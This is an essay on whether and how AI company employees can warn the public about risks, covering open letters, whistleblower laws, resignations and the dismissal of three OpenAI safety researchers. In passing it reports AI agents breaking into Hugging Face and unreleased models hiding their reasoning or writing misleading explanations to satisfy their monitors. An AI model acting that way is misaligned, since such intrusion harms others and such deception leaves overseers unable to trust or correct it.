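On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The prominent AI researchers Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The letter argued that companies knew things about the limits and dangers of their systems that the public did not, and that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" to anyone but the companies.

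The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- A company should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
- It should give staff an anonymous way to reach its board, regulators and an independent body with relevant expertise.
- It should let current and former staff raise concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
- It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

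They accepted that employees should try an adequate anonymous channel, once one existed, before going public. That was a considerable concession, since a company could argue for a long time about whether its channel was adequate.

Six of the open letter's thirteen signatories withheld their names. Four of the five current employees did so, compared with two of the eight former ones. The only current employee who signed by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, so no one then working at OpenAI signed by name. Thirteen people are too few to prove much, but the pattern is what we would expect if fear for their jobs kept people quiet.

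Both anonymous former employees had worked at OpenAI, which had promised twelve days earlier not to take away vested equity. They may not have trusted the promise, or may not have received it. They may also have worried about how future employers would react, because few companies offer this kind of work.

*The Open Letter*, an article from CASMI, a centre at Northwestern University, complained that a letter which should have warned the public about AI was mostly about an agreement its signatories had signed. The complaint is partly fair, because readers learned almost nothing new about any particular system. But the letter explained why its signatories could not say more. A detailed warning would have meant publishing the kind of information their agreements covered.

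The Decoder reported at the time that OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline and had recently formed a safety committee that included Altman. In July, insiders said that the company's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators, which OpenAI denied. It published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized the policy for offering few specific guarantees and for sending reports through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. Employees who fear losing their jobs over a report may not want to give it to their employer's lawyers.

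### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect an employee only if she reports a breach of the law. They work well for accounting fraud, but not for an engineer like Dan Applegate, who wrote about a danger in an aircraft that the regulator had approved. Many of the risks that worry AI researchers are also legal.

| Measure | Who is covered | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
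| SB 53 (California) | Employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of the law, and catastrophic dangers | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (United States) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failure to respond to a specific danger | Still a bill in November 2026 |
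| AI Act reporting channel (European Union) | People who work with companies that supply AI models | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Open since November 2025 |

According to Sayidali and colleagues, SB 53 protects a safety disclosure only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents might break into Hugging Face would have struggled to show that the break-in could do that much harm. The law also leaves out most of the people who build the models. A researcher who notices something frightening while training a model may have no formal responsibility for safety, just as Keith Coates at Marshall had none for the shuttle's motor.

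The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people and more dangers. It would protect anyone who reasonably believes she is reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. American government employees have worked under that standard for decades. *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (The Legal 500, 2026) explains that an AI company's failure to respond properly to such a danger would itself be a violation that staff could report. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress must always pass in some form.

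AI researchers could still have difficulty with the word "specific". An engineer can point to a faulty latch or seal, but a researcher who thinks that a system two generations ahead may escape human control is describing a danger that does not exist yet. A court might decide that she had offered a general opinion about the future.

The European channel covers only breaches of the law, but these can include failures to manage large-scale risks. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks, so an employee who knew that her company had skipped the assessment could report a breach. The EU's general protection for whistleblowers was due to cover such reports from August 2026.

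Both American measures protect reports to officials and superiors, and neither is designed for someone who goes to a newspaper or posts a warning online. This is a reasonable compromise for a company with secrets to keep, but public warnings are the ones that have drawn the most attention to AI.

An employee who is dismissed after raising a concern also has to show why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor her former colleagues can tell who is right, so her colleagues have to guess what would happen if they objected to a launch.

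Congress may also replace California's law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The package began as a draft with its own whistleblower protections, so employees might end up better or worse protected than they are now. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin accuses Anthropic of circulating a draft federal bill that would cancel most of the same state laws. If he is right, Anthropic, whose staff warn of catastrophe, has been lobbying to remove some of the rules meant to make such warnings public.

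### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A day later, more than 1,200 had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

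Two years earlier, no current OpenAI employee had signed by name a letter that asked only for the freedom to speak. But chief executives and chief scientists signed the new letter, which accused no company of wrongdoing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said the world might at some point need to slow AI development and that it hoped to help build the means to do so. A junior researcher who signed was agreeing with her bosses. The letter asked for the ability to slow down later if it proved necessary, so even someone who thought the current pace was safe could support it.

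In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter to their chief executive, Andy Jassy, warning that the company's AI would do "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth". *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the signatories were unnamed. The two letters drew similar numbers of signatures, but the Amazon employees were opposing their own management. That may not be the only reason they withheld their names, because the letters differed in many other ways. For example, Amazon's staff were worried about jobs and the climate as well as AI itself.

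The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many employees agree. If a hypothetical 5,000 people at these companies work on advanced models, 1,134 signatures equal 23 per cent of them, but if 20,000 do, only 6 per cent. Google and Meta also employ many people who don't work on such models. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter, or thought it too weak. Some who did sign may have been following their chief executive.

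The clearest comparison with a known headcount is a letter from a different dispute. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer. Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the safety of future systems, apparently did not sign. The letter shows that employees of AI companies can sign a confrontational letter almost unanimously within days. These employees had the former chief executive on their side and could expect to gain from his return. They also had less to fear than a lone critic because nearly all their colleagues had signed, and the few who did not sign were probably the ones who felt at risk.

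Altman's return also supports Wiblin's argument that employees have more power than they use. Wiblin thinks AI companies worry that their staff will come to see them as the villains, which would make it harder to keep and hire people. A few hundred researchers with rare skills have a lot of leverage if they act together, far more than an engineer whom her company can replace in a week.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei

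Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was a clearer case of someone speaking against his employer. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its basic knowledge, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry altogether.

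The whistleblower who resigned from Anthropic over safety had been there for four months, and the company's equity starts to vest after six. He said in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by pushing up Anthropic's valuation. He could have collected his first instalment by waiting another two months, so he probably did not act for money. But he still owned equity in OpenAI, and the value of the Anthropic equity he gave up is unknown. Other researchers who resigned over safety had mostly stayed for years and presumably left with their equity.

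Coxon did not expose any wrongdoing, though headlines called him a whistleblower. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the race to make companies cut corners in future. SB 53 would have been of little use to him, since he had no incident to report and safety was not his job. His warning was a judgment about where the industry was heading, which is hard to check. However, he had seen unreleased systems at two companies, which few people who argue about AI in public have done.

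The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. His estimate of the risk of extinction got most of the attention. It was more awkward for his employer that he also said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and were not clearly on track to have one, but he added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

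Hubinger's statement is unusual because he made it under his own name, about his own company and the subject he was responsible for, and stayed. It shows that one employee could do this at Anthropic in September 2026, but not that any employee could, since he was senior and his opinion was close to that of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 12 September, Amodei wrote in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", adding that this did not mean halting training (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous*, 2026). Hubinger endorsed the essay the same day.

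After that, an Anthropic employee who said AI development was moving too fast was repeating company policy. Her statement might be sincere, but it was no longer evidence that she was willing to defy anyone. To show that, she would have had to say that Amodei's proposal was too weak, or that Anthropic should stop before its competitors did.

In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz calls Coxon's resignation the tipping point in a "preference cascade", in which people who had privately agreed for some time began to say so once others had. Katja Grace's account of how concern spreads is similar, as is the worked example, in which the second expert to warn risks much less than the first. The speed of the response supports Mowshowitz, because Hubinger can hardly have formed his opinion overnight.

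But some researchers had probably changed their minds that summer, which would also produce more warnings. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter came out in the same month as OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and six weeks before Coxon resigned. The AI commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the companies began to shift in June, as internal tests showed models becoming more persistent and more capable. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that this is only his personal experience. If he is right, some of the people who seemed to be breaking a long silence had only recently become worried.

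An anonymous survey repeated every few months inside the companies could show why employees' public statements of worry increased. If private worry had been high all along, employees had been holding back, but if it rose along with the public statements, they were responding to what they saw.

### Resignations and dismissals at OpenAI

On 3 October 2026 *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for its major releases and had overseen them for 12 frontier models, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He argued that releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it guarantees regular failures, and that the failures were getting bigger. He thought developers of advanced AI should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports.

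Robinson's job had been to tell the public about the risks of OpenAI's models, in documents that OpenAI approved. Those reports could describe how a model had misbehaved in a test, but they were not a place to argue that OpenAI's culture was unfit for the work. He made that argument only after he left. An expert can therefore be open about a product's faults while staying quiet about the organisation that makes it. Boisjoly likewise wrote frankly about O-rings in his memos but talked publicly about his managers' behaviour only after the accident.

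Robinson admitted that he had hired a public relations firm, but said the decision to speak was his own. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. In his essay, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he called a resignation like his "something of a cliché". Being the latest in a line of critics probably made it easier for him to speak, though it also made his warning less surprising to readers.

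Counting these resignations can easily overstate how many insiders fear extinction. Mowshowitz says Robinson is not especially worried about extinction and is concerned mainly with more ordinary failures. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over the prospect of advertising in ChatGPT, while Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic and wrote in a letter that "the world is in peril". Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reported the two departures together. Hitzig and Sharma both criticised the direction of an AI company, but only Sharma's letter could be read as a warning of catastrophe, and it was vague about what the catastrophe would be.

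Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said he was told, with nothing in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' thinking. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

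OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. In the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the decision was "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of the breach, saying it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

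Either account could be true. A company has the right to fire people who leak its secrets, and it can't always prove a leak in public without revealing more. It could also use a rule about sensitive information to get rid of critics, because almost anything worth telling an outside investigator is sensitive. According to the researchers' letter, as described in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing his material.

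The dismissals could frighten the remaining staff even if OpenAI was in the right. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Wang as writing that the message to them was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". A colleague who does not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it. The safest course is to say less to outsiders, but OpenAI was relying on outsiders to check its work. The law would not obviously protect a colleague who talked to METR, since METR is neither a regulator nor her superior.

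OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the three individuals or making its secrets less secure. It could tell its staff in writing what they may share with outside investigators, and have someone independent review any dismissal that follows.

### What employees still say anonymously

By November 2026 the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI had called for some kind of restraint. Yet employees who told a journalist about their companies' unreleased models did so anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who described a widening gap between what the models could do and how well people could control them. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, some sources thought the problem could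 be solved, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Several said that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

The two dozen anonymous sources are a small part of the two companies' staff, and a reporter who asks about danger will mostly hear from people who see it. Their accounts are also hard to check. Still, what they would say only anonymously is informative. They withheld their names from claims about particular unreleased models and criticism of particular executives, although plenty of their colleagues had by then said publicly that AI might kill everyone. Confidentiality agreements cover claims about unreleased models, and executives are likely to resent criticism from their staff. Embarrassment about sounding alarmist explains this pattern poorly, since extinction is a more alarming subject than an executive's judgment.

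Equity may also have discouraged them, even without any clause about criticism. Anthropic had sold shares to the public by then, and IBTimes UK reports that the shares fell below their original price for the first time on the morning the article appeared. The article may not have caused the fall, but an employee who holds shares in a listed company can see how bad news affects her savings and her colleagues'.

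The companies had their own reasons for not saying more. In a reply reported by IBTimes UK, an Anthropic spokesperson said that a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic might delay its work at its own expense. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases. A company may withhold a finding because it does not yet understand it, because publishing it would show attackers a weakness, or because it wants to protect its share price. An engineer who knows about it may disagree with the company's decision but have no right to publish the finding, and outsiders cannot distinguish her silence from the company's.

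Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly. A summons from a congressional committee would give them some of the cover that Grace thinks a fire alarm gives cautious people, because they would not have chosen to make a fuss. Their confidentiality agreements would be harder to use against them, and the committee could ask questions they had never felt free to raise.
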